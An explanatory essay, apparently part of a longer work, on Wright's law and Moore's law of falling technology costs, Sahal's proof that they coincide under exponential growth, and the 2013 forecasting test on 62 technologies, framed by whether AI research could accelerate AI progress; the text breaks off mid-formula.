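# Wright's law, Moore's law and whether learning from experience could make AI progress explosive

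## Two rules for falling costs: Wright in 1936 and Moore in 1965

Wright's law and Moore's law are empirical rules about how fast technologies get cheaper. Under Wright's law, the cost of making one unit of a product falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number ever made doubles. Under Moore's law, in the general form that forecasters now use, the cost falls by a fixed percentage each year. Theodore Paul Wright, an American aeronautical engineer, published the first rule in 1936. The second grew out of a 1965 magazine article by Gordon Moore, who directed research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor and later co-founded Intel.

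Under Wright's law, progress speeds up when more work is done, while under Moore's law it depends only on time. This difference matters for forecasts of artificial intelligence because AI systems now do part of the research that improves AI, so they could make the experience they benefit from accumulate faster.

### What Wright measured

In 1922, Wright began to study how the cost of aircraft varied with quantity, according to *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses* (Colasuonno, 1967). By 1936 he was director of engineering at the aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright. He plotted cost, and separately its components, against the airplane's number in the order of production. The curves fell steeply and then flattened. They looked like straight lines on logarithmic scales, where equal distances stand for equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 2 takes up as much room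 as the step from 50 to 100.

Wright had little data. Mishina notes in *Learning by New Experiences*, a study of wartime bomber production, that one of Wright's series covered fewer than 150 aircraft and the other fewer than 40, or about seven and five doublings respectively. Colasuonno reports that Wright nevertheless changed the slope of his total-cost curve at the 100th, 1,000th and 10,000th aircraft. With series that short, the later segments must have been projections. Wright also assumed that the manufacturer made no major design changes during the run.

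In modern notation the rule is

C = C₁ × X^(−w)

where C is the cost of the latest unit and C₁ the cost of the first. X is experience, meaning the cumulative total of what producers have made so far, such as all the aircraft of one type or all the solar panels in history. The power w is the experience exponent. Doubling X multiplies the cost by 2^(−w) whatever the starting point, so the percentage cut per doubling is always the same. That cut is the learning rate, and it equals 1 − 2^(−w). An exponent of 0.32 gives a learning rate of about 20%, and an exponent of 1 means that cost halves with every doubling.

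If the first unit of a product on a 20% curve costs $100, the second costs $80, the fourth $64 and the eighth $51. Each step cuts the cost by a fifth but takes twice as many additional units as the step before. The first cut takes one more unit, the fourth takes eight and the tenth takes 512.

The example applies the rule to the cost of a single unit, as most later writers do. Wright applied it to the average labor cost of all the units so far. The unit version came from J. R. Crawford, who worked with data on aircraft production in the Second World War. Suppose the first airplane takes 100 hours and the learning rate is 20% per doubling. The second airplane takes 80 hours in the unit version but only 60 in Wright's, because the first two must average 80. After the first few units, the ratio between the two versions is nearly constant and both curves fall with the same exponent, so the choice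 affects the pricing of an early contract but hardly changes a long-run trend.

Wright found that the labor needed to build an aircraft fell by about 20% with each doubling of cumulative output. Mishina found that a simple fit for Boeing's main B-17 bomber plant during the war gives an exponent of 0.472, which means labor hours per airframe fell by 27.9% with each doubling. Terzi and Nicoli (2026) estimated in *From Sputnik to Starship* that, from 1960 to 2025, the cost of sending a kilogram to orbit fell by about 21% with each doubling of the total payload launched.

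Solar panels are the best-known modern case, and their price record shows how to calculate the exponent. In Our World in Data's *Learning curves*, the price falls from $106 per watt in 1976 to $0.38 in 2019, a factor of about 281. Cumulative capacity, the measure of experience, grows from 0.3 to 578,553 megawatts, a factor of about 1.9 million, or almost 21 doublings. Dividing the logarithm of the price factor by the logarithm of the capacity factor gives w = 0.39, or a learning rate of about 24%. Our World in Data gets 19.3% from the same end points because it mistakenly uses the price ratio per doubling as the exponent. Its headline figure of 20% is sounder because it is based on an average over many published studies. A few percentage points matter over so many doublings, since a learning rate of exactly 20% would have given a 2019 price of about $1 per watt.

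The prices of many products have not kept falling as cumulative output grew. Our World in Data lists bicycles, refrigerators and coal power plants as examples.

### What Moore observed

*Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965) describes a trade-off in manufacturing integrated circuits, which carry many electronic components, such as transistors, on one piece of silicon. Putting more components on the same piece spreads the cost of the silicon and its package, so at first the cost per component is almost inversely proportional to their number. But more complicated circuits fail more often in manufacture, and past a certain point the losses outweigh the savings. The cost per component is therefore lowest at a particular number of components, which depends on the date.

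In 1965 that number was about 50. It had roughly doubled every year, and Moore saw no reason for the rate to change much for at least ten years, which would bring the number to 65,000 by 1975. He had little more data than Wright. The Computer History Museum's *1965* describes a line through five points, dated from 1959 to 1964. Starting from one transistor in 1959, sixteen annual doublings give 65,536 in 1975.

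Moore also made a less-quoted forecast about cost. He expected the manufacturing cost per component to fall to a tenth of its 1965 level by 1970, a drop of about 37% a year at a constant rate.

Ten years later, in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) divided the roughly 65,000-fold growth in components per chip since 1959 into three sources. Larger chips accounted for a factor of about 20 and finer lines for a factor of about 32, together 640. He attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", by which designers had learned to waste less of the surface on wiring and on the gaps that isolate components from one another. This was the largest contribution, but Moore thought it could add at most another factor of four, while chip area and line width could go on improving as before. He concluded that by the end of the decade the number of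 components might double every two years instead of every year.

Transistor counts in Our World in Data's *What is Moore's Law?* (2023) show that chip makers kept to roughly that pace for more than half a century. The pace stayed steady partly because engineers came to treat the law, which Carver Mead named, as a schedule they had to meet. For this reason, the Computer History Museum calls it a self-fulfilling prophecy.

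Both of Moore's papers are about the number of components on a chip. The step to a general rule about cost came from later writers. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) lays out the reasoning: the trend in components implies an exponential fall in the cost per transistor, and one can then ask whether the costs of other technologies fall in the same way. The general rule is

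C(t) = C₀ × e^(−mt)

where t is time in years, C₀ is the cost at the start and m is the rate of cost decline. With m = 0.10, for instance, cost falls by about 9.5% a year.

Under this rule, all technologies follow the same form of curve, but at different rates. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) drew on records for 53 technologies and described costs as tending to fall exponentially at rates that depend on the technology. *Data-Driven Investment Decision-Making* (2018) surveys earlier measurements, which put yearly improvement in performance between 3.1% and 65%. According to *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* by Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), beer and offshore gas pipelines follow Moore's law in this sense, but more slowly than chips.

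### A power law and an exponential

Wright's law is a power law, in which experience is raised to a fixed power. Moore's law in its general form is an exponential, in which the base is fixed and time is in the exponent. Taking logarithms turns each into the equation of a straight line, but on different graphs. Wright's law becomes log C = log C₁ − w log X, which is a straight line with slope −w when both axes are logarithmic. Under Moore's law, log C falls linearly with time t, so the line is straight when only the cost axis is logarithmic.

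The two rules differ in practice when a factory makes the same number of units every year. Suppose it makes 100 a year. Its experience reaches 100 units after one year, 200 after two, 400 after four and 800 after eight. Each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and so does each 20% cut in cost. The table compares this factory with a technology whose cost falls by 20% each year, with both costs set to 100 at the end of year 1.

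| End of year | Total made so far | Cost under Wright's law (20% per doubling, constant output) | Cost under Moore's law (20% per year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 200 | 80 | 80 |
| 4 | 400 | 64 | 51 |
| 8 | 800 | 51 | 21 |
| 16 | 1,600 | 41 | 3.5 |

After ten years of steady production, the factory's costs fall by only 3% over the next year, and after twenty years by 1.6%. Costs keep falling, but more and more slowly. To keep the yearly percentage saving constant under Wright's law, the factory would have to double its cumulative total at regular intervals, so its output would have to grow exponentially.

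### Effort or the calendar

If the two rules are taken as claims about what makes costs fall, they imply opposite policies. Nagy and colleagues describe Moore's law as a claim that progress is inexorable, depending on time and not on anything a company or government controls, including research spending. In the usual interpretation of Wright's law, cumulative production is a proxy for the effort people have put into a technology, and what they learn accumulates without loss. A government that placed a large early order for solar panels would make panels cheap years sooner if Wright's law were the true cause, but if Moore's law were, it could have waited and paid the same low price on the same date.

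Neither formula shows what causes costs to fall, and Wright may not have had a cause in mind. Mishina thinks it quite possible that Wright did not care whether the horizontal axis showed cumulative output or the rate of output. Airplanes took so long to build, and buyers ordered so few, that monthly output was hard to measure, and each airplane's sequence number was the convenient alternative. Later writers added the idea that this number measures experience.

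Researchers have proposed several explanations for why costs fall as cumulative output grows. The most familiar is learning by doing, in which workers get quicker with practice and tell engineers which parts of a design cause trouble. Wright's list of causes begins with the growing proficiency of the workman, but it also includes spreading set-up time over more units and tooling that lets less skilled people do the job. Mishina points out how closely this matches Adam Smith's 1776 account of the pin factory, where the gains came from dividing up the work, which a large volume of output made possible. On that view, much of what looks like learning is economy of scale, meaning that a plant with a high rate of output has lower unit costs however long it has been running. Learning and scale are hard to separate because cumulative output is the rate of output added up over time, and in most of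 the records both rise together.

Research may also help explain why costs fall as production experience grows. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, cite an earlier study of the chemical industry in which costs followed production experience most closely for products on which the company had also run specific research projects. Experience may then matter because a large volume of production makes research worth paying for. Investment in better machinery and ideas from other industries could also lower costs, and those ideas need not depend on the product's own output.

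The scope of the data also affects what a learning rate means. Terzi and Nicoli found that within a single family of rockets, launch costs fell by only about 6% for each doubling of that family's total payload, against 21% for each doubling of the whole industry's. Because the two percentages are based on different totals, one cannot simply be subtracted from the other. But the same data show that over the past three decades, moving payload to cheaper rockets lowered the average cost more than learning within each family did. An industry-wide curve like this includes the effects of competition and the replacement of old designs as well as practice.

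The Boston Consulting Group (BCG), which made the curve popular with managers, considered the effect beyond question, but in 1973 BCG's *The Experience Curve* still described its basic mechanism as unexplained. In 2020 Lafond and colleagues wrote that the relative importance of the various channels was still debated. It is hard even to tell from a cost record alone whether costs fall with experience or with time, because the two rules can coincide when output grows exponentially, as Sahal proved in 1979.

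## Sahal's proof of 1979 that the two rules can coincide

In *A Theory of Progress Functions* (1979), Devendra Sahal proved that if a product's experience grows exponentially, Wright's law and Moore's law give the same cost at every date. The proof needs only a few lines of algebra. Sahal had already tried to explain another power law in *A Formulation of the Pareto Distribution* (1978).

### The derivation

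Wright's law is C = C₁ × X^(−w). Suppose that experience starts at X₀ and grows exponentially at the continuous yearly rate g:

X = X₀ × e^(gt)

Putting this expression in place of X gives

C = C₁ × (X₀ × e^(gt))^(−w) = C₁ × X₀^(−w) × e^(−wgt)

The factors C₁ and X₀^(−w) do not change with time, and their product is simply the cost at time zero, C₀. So

C = C₀ × e^(−mt), with m = w × g

This is Moore's law, and the yearly rate of cost decline, m, is the experience exponent times the growth rate of experience. If the exponent is 0.322 (a 20% cut in cost per doubling of experience) and experience grows at a continuous rate of 0.20, or about 22% a year, then m is 0.064 and cost falls by about 6.2% a year.

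*Model-based and empirical analyses of stochastic fluctuations in economy and finance* (2024) points out that the two curves are easy to confuse. Cost is still a power law in experience, and it falls exponentially with time only because experience grows exponentially with time.

The argument also runs backwards, which is how Nagy and colleagues present it. Start from Moore's law, keep the assumption that experience grows exponentially, and eliminate time. Solving the growth equation for t gives t = ln(X/X₀)/g, and putting that into C = C₀ × e^(−mt) gives

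C = C₀ × (X/X₀)^(−m/g)

This is Wright's law with w = m/g. A technology can therefore fit an experience curve exactly even if its makers learn nothing from making it. Suppose that advances in other industries cut its cost by 10% a year, regardless of experience. An analyst who plots cost against experience will find a learning rate of 33% if experience grows by 20% a year, and 16.5% if it grows by 50%. The fit is exact both times, and the learning rates differ only because experience grew at different speeds.

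McNerney, Farmer and Trancik (2010), in *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future*, conclude that the two rules can both hold when cumulative production grows exponentially. The converse is also true. If both rules hold for the same product, X^(−w) must be proportional to e^(−mt), so cumulative production X must be proportional to e^((m/w)t). If cumulative production grows in any other way, the two rules cannot both hold exactly.

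### From yearly output to experience

Sahal's condition applies to cumulative output, but industry statistics usually report yearly output. If yearly output grows exponentially, cumulative output eventually grows at the same rate.

Take a product with an output of 100 units in its first year and 25% more in each later year. The total made by the end of year n is

X = 100 × (1.25^n − 1) / 0.25

The total is 100 after one year and 225 after two, a rise of 125%. It rises by 42% in the fifth year, 28% in the eleventh and 25.3% in the twenty-first. The early rises are larger because of the "−1" in the formula, which is there because production began from nothing. As 1.25^n grows, the "−1" matters less and the total settles at about four times the coming year's output, so experience and output then grow at the same rate.

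Few records begin with the first unit, so researchers must estimate how much experience producers already had. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) divide output in the first recorded year by its yearly growth rate, which gives the total producers would have reached if output had always grown at that rate. For a product first recorded at 1,000 units a year, the estimate is 10,000 units if output grows by 10% a year and 100,000 if it grows by 1%.

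The correction greatly affects slow-growing products, because a large starting total makes experience grow slowly and so raises the fitted exponent. For milk, where the record tracks performance instead of cost, the fitted exponent is 2.591. Taken literally, that would mean an 83% improvement per doubling of experience, but at the fitted growth rate of 0.007 a doubling takes about a century. The method also assumes exponential growth before the record began, which removes the start-up effect and can make experience look more exponential than a count from the true first unit would.

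Experience also grows more steadily than output, because it is a running total. When output grows by 10% a year, one year's production is only about a tenth of everything made before, so if a recession halves output for a year, experience still grows by about 5%. Lafond and colleagues derived a formula for this effect, treating output as a random walk with an upward trend. The variance of experience growth is approximately the variance of output growth multiplied by tanh(g/2), where g is the trend growth rate of output and tanh is the hyperbolic tangent. When growth is slow, tanh(g/2) is close to g/2. At g = 0.10, the standard deviation of experience growth is about 22% as large as that of output growth. In their data, the yearly growth of primary aluminum output has a standard deviation of 0.256, against 0.040 for the growth of experience. Experience can therefore grow at an almost constant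 rate even in an industry with erratic production.

The proof does not explain why output should grow exponentially. Jessika Trancik and other researchers later checked 62 technologies and found that output grew roughly exponentially in most of them. She said in Scientific American's *Moore's Law Found to Apply to Evolution of Technologies Beyond Transistors* that one would not necessarily expect this.

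### When experience does not grow at a steady rate

A more general rule covers every pattern of growth. In the logarithmic form of Wright's law, log C = log C₁ − w log X, the term log C₁ never changes, so any change in log C is −w times the change in log X. At every moment, therefore,

rate of cost decline = w × growth rate of experience at that moment

The growth rate on the right is current yearly output divided by everything made so far. Sahal's formula m = wg is the special case in which this ratio stays constant. Lafond and colleagues fit the general form of Wright's law by relating each year's change in log cost to that year's change in log experience.

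Neither law allows costs to rise if its parameter is positive. Cumulative output can never shrink, so Wright's law with a positive exponent allows costs only to fall or stay the same, while Moore's law with a positive m requires them to fall. Yet McNerney and colleagues found that the construction cost of American coal plants fell from 1902 to 1970 and then rose until 1990, at least partly because of pollution controls. They also cite the Ford Model T, whose cost followed Wright's law well until Ford replaced it with better and more expensive cars. Using a constant exponent means assuming that the product has to meet the same requirements throughout.

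The table applies the general rule to four patterns of growth, assuming that cost falls 20% with each doubling of experience (w = 0.322). Here t is the number of years since the start, s is the number of years since output stopped growing, and T is the date at which experience becomes infinite.

| Pattern of growth | Yearly rate of cost decline | Time needed for each further 20% cut |
|---|---|---|
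| Constant output | 0.322 / t | Twice as long as the one before |
| Experience doubling every two years | 0.112 | Always two years |
| Output levels off after such doubling | 0.322 / (2.9 + s) | 2.9 years, then 5.8, then 11.5 |
| Experience infinite at date T | 0.322 / (T − t) | Half as long as the one before |

When output is constant, experience is proportional to time, so cost falls as a power of time, t^(−w). On a 20% curve, halving the cost takes about 8.6 times as much experience. A factory that has run at a constant rate for ten years will therefore halve its cost by about year 86, and halve it again by about year 740. BCG argued in 1973 that because this slowdown was familiar from direct labor on an unchanging job, managers had overlooked how much they could gain by changing the elements of the job as volume grew.

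If experience doubles every two years, its growth rate g is 0.347 and m is 0.322 × 0.347 = 0.112, so cost falls by about 10.6% a year. It halves every 6.2 years and reaches a tenth of its starting level after about 21 years. Over twenty years, output grows 1,024-fold while unit cost falls to 11% of its starting level, so total spending on the product rises about 110-fold. An industry can sustain this growth while it is small, but eventually it runs out of buyers, materials or money.

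Suppose that output grows in this way for many years and then levels off. Under Wright's law, costs immediately start to fall more slowly, even though production remains at its highest level ever, because a constant yearly output is a shrinking fraction of the cumulative total. Costs are falling by about 4% a year after five years and by 2.5% a year after ten. Under Moore's law, they would still be falling by 10.6% a year. Ten years after output levels off, cost is 62% of what it was at the start of that decade under Wright's law and 33% under Moore's law, although the two rules fitted the earlier data equally well.

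Progress can slow even while output grows. If output rises by the same number of units every year, experience grows roughly as the square of time. Cost then falls at twice the percentage rate it would under constant output, but that rate still shrinks toward zero.

Satellites are a real example, with lifespan in place of cost. In *Moore's law, Wright's law and the Countdown to Exponential Space*, Berleant, Kodali and colleagues (2021) fitted both rules to the average lifespan of satellites. They measured experience by the cumulative number of satellites that had reached the end of their lives. The number added to that total each year rose quickly at first and then leveled off. Both fitted curves rise, but they predict different lifespans for future satellites. The data can't show which prediction is better, because Berleant and colleagues had to leave out every satellite still in orbit, including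 many that may have stopped working long ago.

**Experience that becomes infinite at a finite date.** Suppose that experience grows as X = X₀ × T/(T − t), where T is twenty years. It doubles in the first ten years, again in the next five, and again in the next two and a half, so infinitely many doublings fit into the twenty years. Each doubling cuts cost by 20%. The rate of cost decline rises from 1.6% a year at the start to 3.2% after ten years and 32% after nineteen, and cost reaches zero at year twenty. This is singular growth, which reaches infinity at a finite date. Wright's law produces it here with an ordinary exponent, because all of the acceleration comes from the assumed path of experience.

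No physical quantity can become infinite, so growth of this kind would have to break down before the predicted date, but some records resemble its early part. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011) studied six measures of performance in storing, transmitting and processing information. Five of the six series go back to the nineteenth century. In all six, the doubling time of performance had shortened, and the data ruled out a constant exponential rate. A curve that becomes infinite at a finite date fitted well, but the uncertainty was too large to give a useful date. Two exponentials joined at a break in the trend fitted about as well, and the data could not show which description was right. These records plot performance against time, so they don't show whether experience was the cause.

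In all four patterns, factors other than performance determine how experience grows. If better performance makes experience accumulate faster, the growth rate then depends on the exponent.

### Transistors, memory chips, solar panels and wind turbines

Lafond and colleagues estimated all three quantities for 51 products and technologies. The table compares the fitted exponent with the ratio m/g for four of them. DRAM is the memory chip that holds the data a computer is working on.

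| Technology | Years of data | Rate of cost decline (m) | Growth rate of experience (g) | m/g | Fitted exponent (w) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 38 | 0.498 | 0.582 | 0.856 | 0.849 |
| DRAM | 37 | 0.446 | 0.634 | 0.703 | 0.680 |
| Solar panels | 41 | 0.121 | 0.318 | 0.381 | 0.380 |
| Wind turbines | 19 | 0.038 | 0.357 | 0.106 | 0.071 |

For transistors and solar panels the two figures differ by less than 1%, and for DRAM by about 3%. For solar panels, multiplying the unrounded exponent by the growth rate of experience gives a cost decline of 0.1209 a year, compared with 0.1213 measured directly from prices. A forecaster who expects solar production to keep growing at its past rate will therefore predict almost the same price with either rule.

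This agreement is weaker evidence for Wright's law than it may seem. If experience grew by exactly the same percentage every year, the fitted exponent would equal m/g no matter why costs fell, so a close match mainly shows that experience grew at a steady rate.

Wind turbines fit poorly. Their fitted exponent, 0.071, is a third below the ratio, 0.106, so the learning rate is about 5% by one method and 7% by the other. Wind experience grew very unevenly, by an average of 0.357 a year with a standard deviation of 0.337. The method of Lafond and colleagues gives more weight to years in which experience grew a lot. If the fall in costs had been unrelated to how fast experience grew, this weighting would have produced an exponent of about 0.056. The fitted exponent is closer to that than to the ratio, which suggests that turbine costs did not fall much faster in the years of rapid growth. But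 with only 19 years of data, ordinary noise in the costs could produce a gap of this size even if Wright's law held exactly. Polystyrene (0.285 against 0.163) and primary magnesium (0.196 against 0.131) also fit poorly, and their experience grew unevenly too.

The formula also helps explain why some technologies improve much faster than others. Transistor costs fell by about 39% a year and solar costs by about 11%. As continuous rates, these are 0.498 and 0.121, a ratio of about four. The exponent was about 2.2 times as large for transistors, since a doubling of experience went with a 44% fall in cost, compared with 23% for solar panels. Experience also grew about 1.8 times as fast for transistors. Their cumulative total worldwide doubled about every 14 months, while that of solar panels doubled about every 26. Multiplying 2.2 by 1.8 gives roughly the factor of four.

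If experience with solar panels had grown as fast as experience with transistors, with the exponent unchanged, Wright's law implies that solar costs would have fallen by about 20% a year. That is much faster than they actually fell, but only about half as fast as transistor costs. Even fast growth in experience reduces costs slowly when the exponent is small. For example, experience with wind turbines grew somewhat faster than experience with solar panels, but turbine costs fell less than a third as fast.

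## The 2013 forecasting test on 62 technologies

In 2013, Nagy and colleagues tested how well Wright's law, Moore's law and four other rules from the earlier literature forecast the costs of 62 products and technologies. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, and Moore's law was a close second.

### The data

The researchers took their data from research articles, government reports and market studies. They used every series they could find that gave both output and a price or cost per unit for at least ten consecutive years, as long as the unit kept the same function. The series run for 10 to 39 years and fall into four groups: chemicals, hardware, energy and other. MIT News lists aluminum, manganese, beer, solar cells, aircraft and cars among the products.

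All costs are in inflation-adjusted dollars per unit, which is a crude measure of progress. A transistor on a modern chip performs very differently from the separate transistors of the past, but each counts as one unit. Nagy and colleagues also expected significant measurement errors, and relied on having many data series so that the errors would not all be in the same direction.

Many of the 62 series cover similar kinds of products. Lafond and colleagues later used a very similar set, in which 40 of the 51 products are chemicals, plastics or metals. According to Farmer and Lafond, the chemical data come from a book that BCG published in 1972, so those records end before the 1973 oil price rises.

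### The six rules

In the table, C is unit cost, t is time in years, q is output in the current year and X is experience, including the current year's output. The other letters are constants that the researchers fitted separately for each product.

| Rule | What cost depends on | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Moore | Time | log C = b − mt |
| Wright | Experience | log C = b − w log X |
| Lagged Wright | Experience up to the end of last year | log C = b − w log(X − q) |
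| Goddard | This year's output | log C = b − s log q |
| Sinclair-Klepper-Cohen | This year's output and earlier experience | log C = b − s log q − w log(X − q) |
| Nordhaus | Time and experience | log C = b − mt − w log X |

Goddard's rule attributes falling costs to economies of scale. *Debunking the Learning Curve* (Goddard, 1982) argues from data on American integrated circuits that growing yearly demand lowers costs because it pays for mechanization and larger batches. Under this rule, costs stop falling when yearly output stops growing, whereas under Wright's law they keep falling slowly. Goddard accepted that learning curves fit the data, but objected that cumulative output combines yearly output and time in a single variable.

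The Sinclair-Klepper-Cohen rule predicts cost from both yearly output, as Goddard's rule does, and earlier production experience. It is named after Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen, whose 2000 paper *What's Experience Got to Do With It?* linked the experience effect in one company's 221 specialty chemicals to its research on manufacturing. Production experience had generally not prompted or guided that research. Past output mattered because it was related to expected future output, and the more of a chemical the company expected to make, the more it could gain from lowering its production cost.

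The rule that combines time and experience comes from the Yale economist William Nordhaus. He used it in *The Perils of the Learning Model For Modeling Endogenous Technological Change* (2009) to show how hard it is to distinguish improvement caused by learning from improvement that would have happened anyway.

### How the test worked

Nagy and colleagues tested the rules by hindcasting, which means fitting a rule to the early part of a record and predicting the later part. For a product with prices from 1960 to 1979, they would pretend it was 1970, fit each rule to the earlier data and forecast the cost in every later year. Then they would repeat the process for 1971. Wright's law needs a figure for experience in the forecast year, and for this they used the industry's actual output.

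They scored each forecast by its logarithmic error, the base-10 logarithm of the actual cost minus that of the forecast. If a product turns out to cost $10, a forecast of $20 has an error of −0.3 and a forecast of $5 has an error of +0.3. Missing by a factor of two gives an error of the same size in either direction and at any price, so errors for beer can be compared with errors for computer chips.

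Ranking the rules is harder than averaging these errors. Forecasts made in 1970 and 1971 for the same product tend to miss in the same way, and errors are larger the further ahead a forecast looks. The researchers therefore fitted one statistical model to all the errors together. They ignored the sign of each error and took its square root, because this root error grows roughly in a straight line with the number of years ahead:

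expected root error = (a + a′) + (b + b′) × years ahead

The values of a and b vary only by rule, and the adjustments a′ and b′ vary only by product. The model treats each product's pair of adjustments as a random draw from a bell-shaped distribution, so it needs only 16 parameters, compared with 620 if every product were fitted separately under each of the five rules.

### How large the errors were

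The final comparison used 37,745 forecast errors, 7,549 for each of five rules. The researchers had already dropped Nordhaus's rule because its forecasts were so poor.

For the five remaining rules, the starting error a is between 0.16 and 0.19 and the yearly increase b is between 0.024 and 0.028. Nagy and colleagues summarize this as a root error that grows by about 2.5% a year, meaning that 0.025 is added to it each year, while the miss itself grows much faster. The table converts the root error back into a factor, using 0.175 for a and 0.025 for b.

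| Years ahead | Root error | Typical miss | Likely actual cost if the forecast is $10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | Factor of 1.1 | About $9 or $11 |
| 5 | 0.30 | Factor of 1.2 | About $8 or $12 |
| 10 | 0.425 | Factor of 1.5 | About $7 or $15 |
| 20 | 0.675 | Factor of 2.9 | About $3.50 or $29 |
| 30 | 0.925 | Factor of 7 | About $1.40 or $72 |

These are typical errors, so many forecasts are further off. The thirty-year figure is based on only a few products, because most of the records are shorter than that.

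Part of the one-year error arises because each forecast continues the average trend line instead of starting from the latest price. When a product is selling above its trend, the forecast for the next year therefore shows a sudden drop. Nagy and colleagues considered starting from the last data point but kept the rules in their traditional form, which also gave more stable errors. Farmer and Lafond later found that starting from the latest price gives better forecasts on average, especially for the near future.

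### Which rules did better

Goddard's rule had a significantly larger starting error than any of the others, so it did worst over short periods. The errors of the Sinclair-Klepper-Cohen rule grew significantly faster than those of Goddard's rule and Wright's law, with or without the lag. Moore's law also became somewhat less accurate relative to Wright's law at long horizons, but the difference in error growth was only borderline statistically significant.

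Nagy and colleagues concluded from the poor short-range forecasts of Goddard's rule that cumulative output contains information that yearly output lacks, which suggests a learning effect in addition to economies of scale. They also thought that scale must matter a lot, since Goddard's rule was not far behind. But the rule could do badly at short range even if nobody learned anything, because yearly output is much more erratic than cumulative output. With an exponent s of 0.3, a recession that halves output for a year makes Goddard's rule predict a 23% jump in cost, while the predictions of Wright's law and Moore's law hardly change. Products whose yearly output fell substantially would also test the rule better, but the database contains few of them.

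The rules with two variables overfitted the early data, matching its noise as well as its trend. Suppose that experience has grown at a continuous rate of 0.20 a year and cost has fallen at 0.06. An exponent of 0.3 with no time trend fits these figures exactly. An exponent of 1.3 fits them just as well with a time trend that raises cost by 0.20 a year. Small random variations in the data can determine which fit is chosen. If experience then grows at only 0.10 a year, the fit with the exponent of 0.3 predicts that costs will fall by about 3% a year, while the other predicts that they will rise by about 7%.

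Nordhaus had found this instability in data on American business productivity from 1948 to 2007, where the fitted exponent was 0.278 with experience alone and 2.15 when the formula also included time. In the 2013 test, Nordhaus's rule fitted the early data well but then produced large, inconsistent errors.

### Why the product mattered more than the rule

The differences between products were about ten times as large as the differences between rules. With an average starting error, a typical twenty-year forecast misses by a factor of 2.7 using the best value of b among the five rules and 3.5 using the worst. With the product adjustments b′, the typical miss ranges from a factor of about 1.3 for the most predictable products to about 9 for the least.

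The rules differ so little because output tends to grow exponentially, which makes yearly output and experience rise at the same steady rate. A rule fitted to past costs therefore projects nearly the same yearly percentage fall in cost whether it uses time, yearly output or experience.

Products differ in how steady their costs are. In Lafond and colleagues' data, the yearly change in the logarithm of cost has a standard deviation of 0.023 for sodium and 0.383 for DRAM memory chips. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster also tend to have more erratic costs, though they knew of no reason to expect this in advance. Beer, sodium, refined cane sugar and aluminum were among the easiest products to forecast in the 2013 test.

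Nagy and colleagues found that cumulative output grew roughly exponentially for almost every product, although the fit ranged from very good to rather poor. For each product, they estimated the rate of cost decline m, the growth rate of experience g and the experience exponent w in separate fits. The estimates of w were close to m/g, as Sahal's proof implies for steady growth.

### What the near-tie shows

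The test shows that simple extrapolation can forecast costs with errors of a known size. It provides much less evidence about why costs fall, because the two laws would have forecast nearly equally well whichever one was true. Lafond and colleagues calculated how accurate Wright's law should be if it is exactly right, and found that it clearly outperforms Moore's law only if the growth of experience fluctuates a great deal. Experience grew smoothly in most of their series, and steady growth does not give enough information to estimate the exponent precisely.

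Wright's law and Moore's law would give different forecasts if the growth rate of output changed. When Nagy and colleagues wrote, the output of solar panels was doubling about every three years. If it had begun to double every two years, Wright's law with an exponent of 0.38 would have predicted that costs would fall by about 12% a year instead of 8%, while Moore's law would have predicted no change in the rate. The researchers said their database had too few such cases to tell the laws apart.

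The test also gave Wright's law an advantage by supplying the actual output of later years, which a real forecaster would have to predict. Suppose a forecaster expects experience to grow at a continuous rate of 0.20 a year for ten years, but it grows at only 0.10. With an exponent of 0.32, the cost forecast will be 27% too low even if Wright's law holds perfectly. That is a large error for a method whose typical ten-year error was a factor of 1.5 when it had the correct output. Moore's law did almost as well using only the date. It is therefore at least as practical for an ordinary forecast, and Lafond and colleagues recommend it when past trends continue. Wright's law is more useful for judging a policy that would change output, provided that experience does cause costs to fall.

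Lafond and colleagues warn that the database consists of experience curves from the literature and is not a representative sample. Products were usually included because someone had already chosen to plot their costs against their output, which may favor products that follow Wright's law. Nordhaus raised a related objection in Scientific American: "History is written only about the victors." Technologies that failed in the market rarely leave ten years of data, so the results may not apply to very young technologies.

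The database does include some products that hardly improved. Farmer and Lafond examined 66 series, mostly from the same source, and found no statistically significant fall in cost for 13 of them, including crude oil, nuclear electricity and refined cane sugar. But these are established products, so they do not answer Nordhaus's point about technologies that disappeared.

Lafond and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Alberth that favored Wright's law more strongly than the 2013 test did, finding it vastly superior to a time trend. Alberth made forecasts for a given number of doublings of output, while Nagy and colleagues made them for a given number of years.

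Magee, Basnet and colleagues (2014), in *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance*, favored Moore's law. They studied 28 technology areas and measured effort by patents and revenue as well as by cumulative production. Performance improved exponentially with time in all 28 areas, even where the number of patents did not grow exponentially. A power law relating performance to patents fit equally well in fewer than half of the areas. They concluded that Moore's law better describes long-term progress across many designs, and that experience curves may suit a single design in a single factory. This is evidence against patents as a measure of experience, but weaker evidence against cumulative production, Wright's original measure, because production can grow while the number of patents stays flat.

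In *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026) still consider the two laws the best statistical methods for forecasting average costs, but say the choice between them remains open. Solar power may help to settle it, because solar and wind can't keep growing at current rates, which would have them supplying all the world's useful energy by about 2036. Under Moore's law, with solar costs falling at a steady yearly rate, they expect solar electricity to cost about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050. Under Wright's law, with plausible paths for future output, they expect $12 to $15. They consider this gap small compared with the uncertainty of the forecasts.

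### Faster-than-exponential progress in information technology

The records in the 2013 test are too short to show whether exponential trends last for a century. The 2011 study by Nagy and colleagues used much longer records of information technology, which Koh and Magee published in 2006. These records cover storage from punch cards to optical disks and computing from mechanical calculators to supercomputers. The six measures are storage per unit of volume, transmission capacity, calculations per second, and a version of each that takes cost into account.

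The researchers kept only the data points that set a new record for performance. The historical data have many gaps, and this way they needed to know only the best technology at each date. They then fitted the curve

y = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ)

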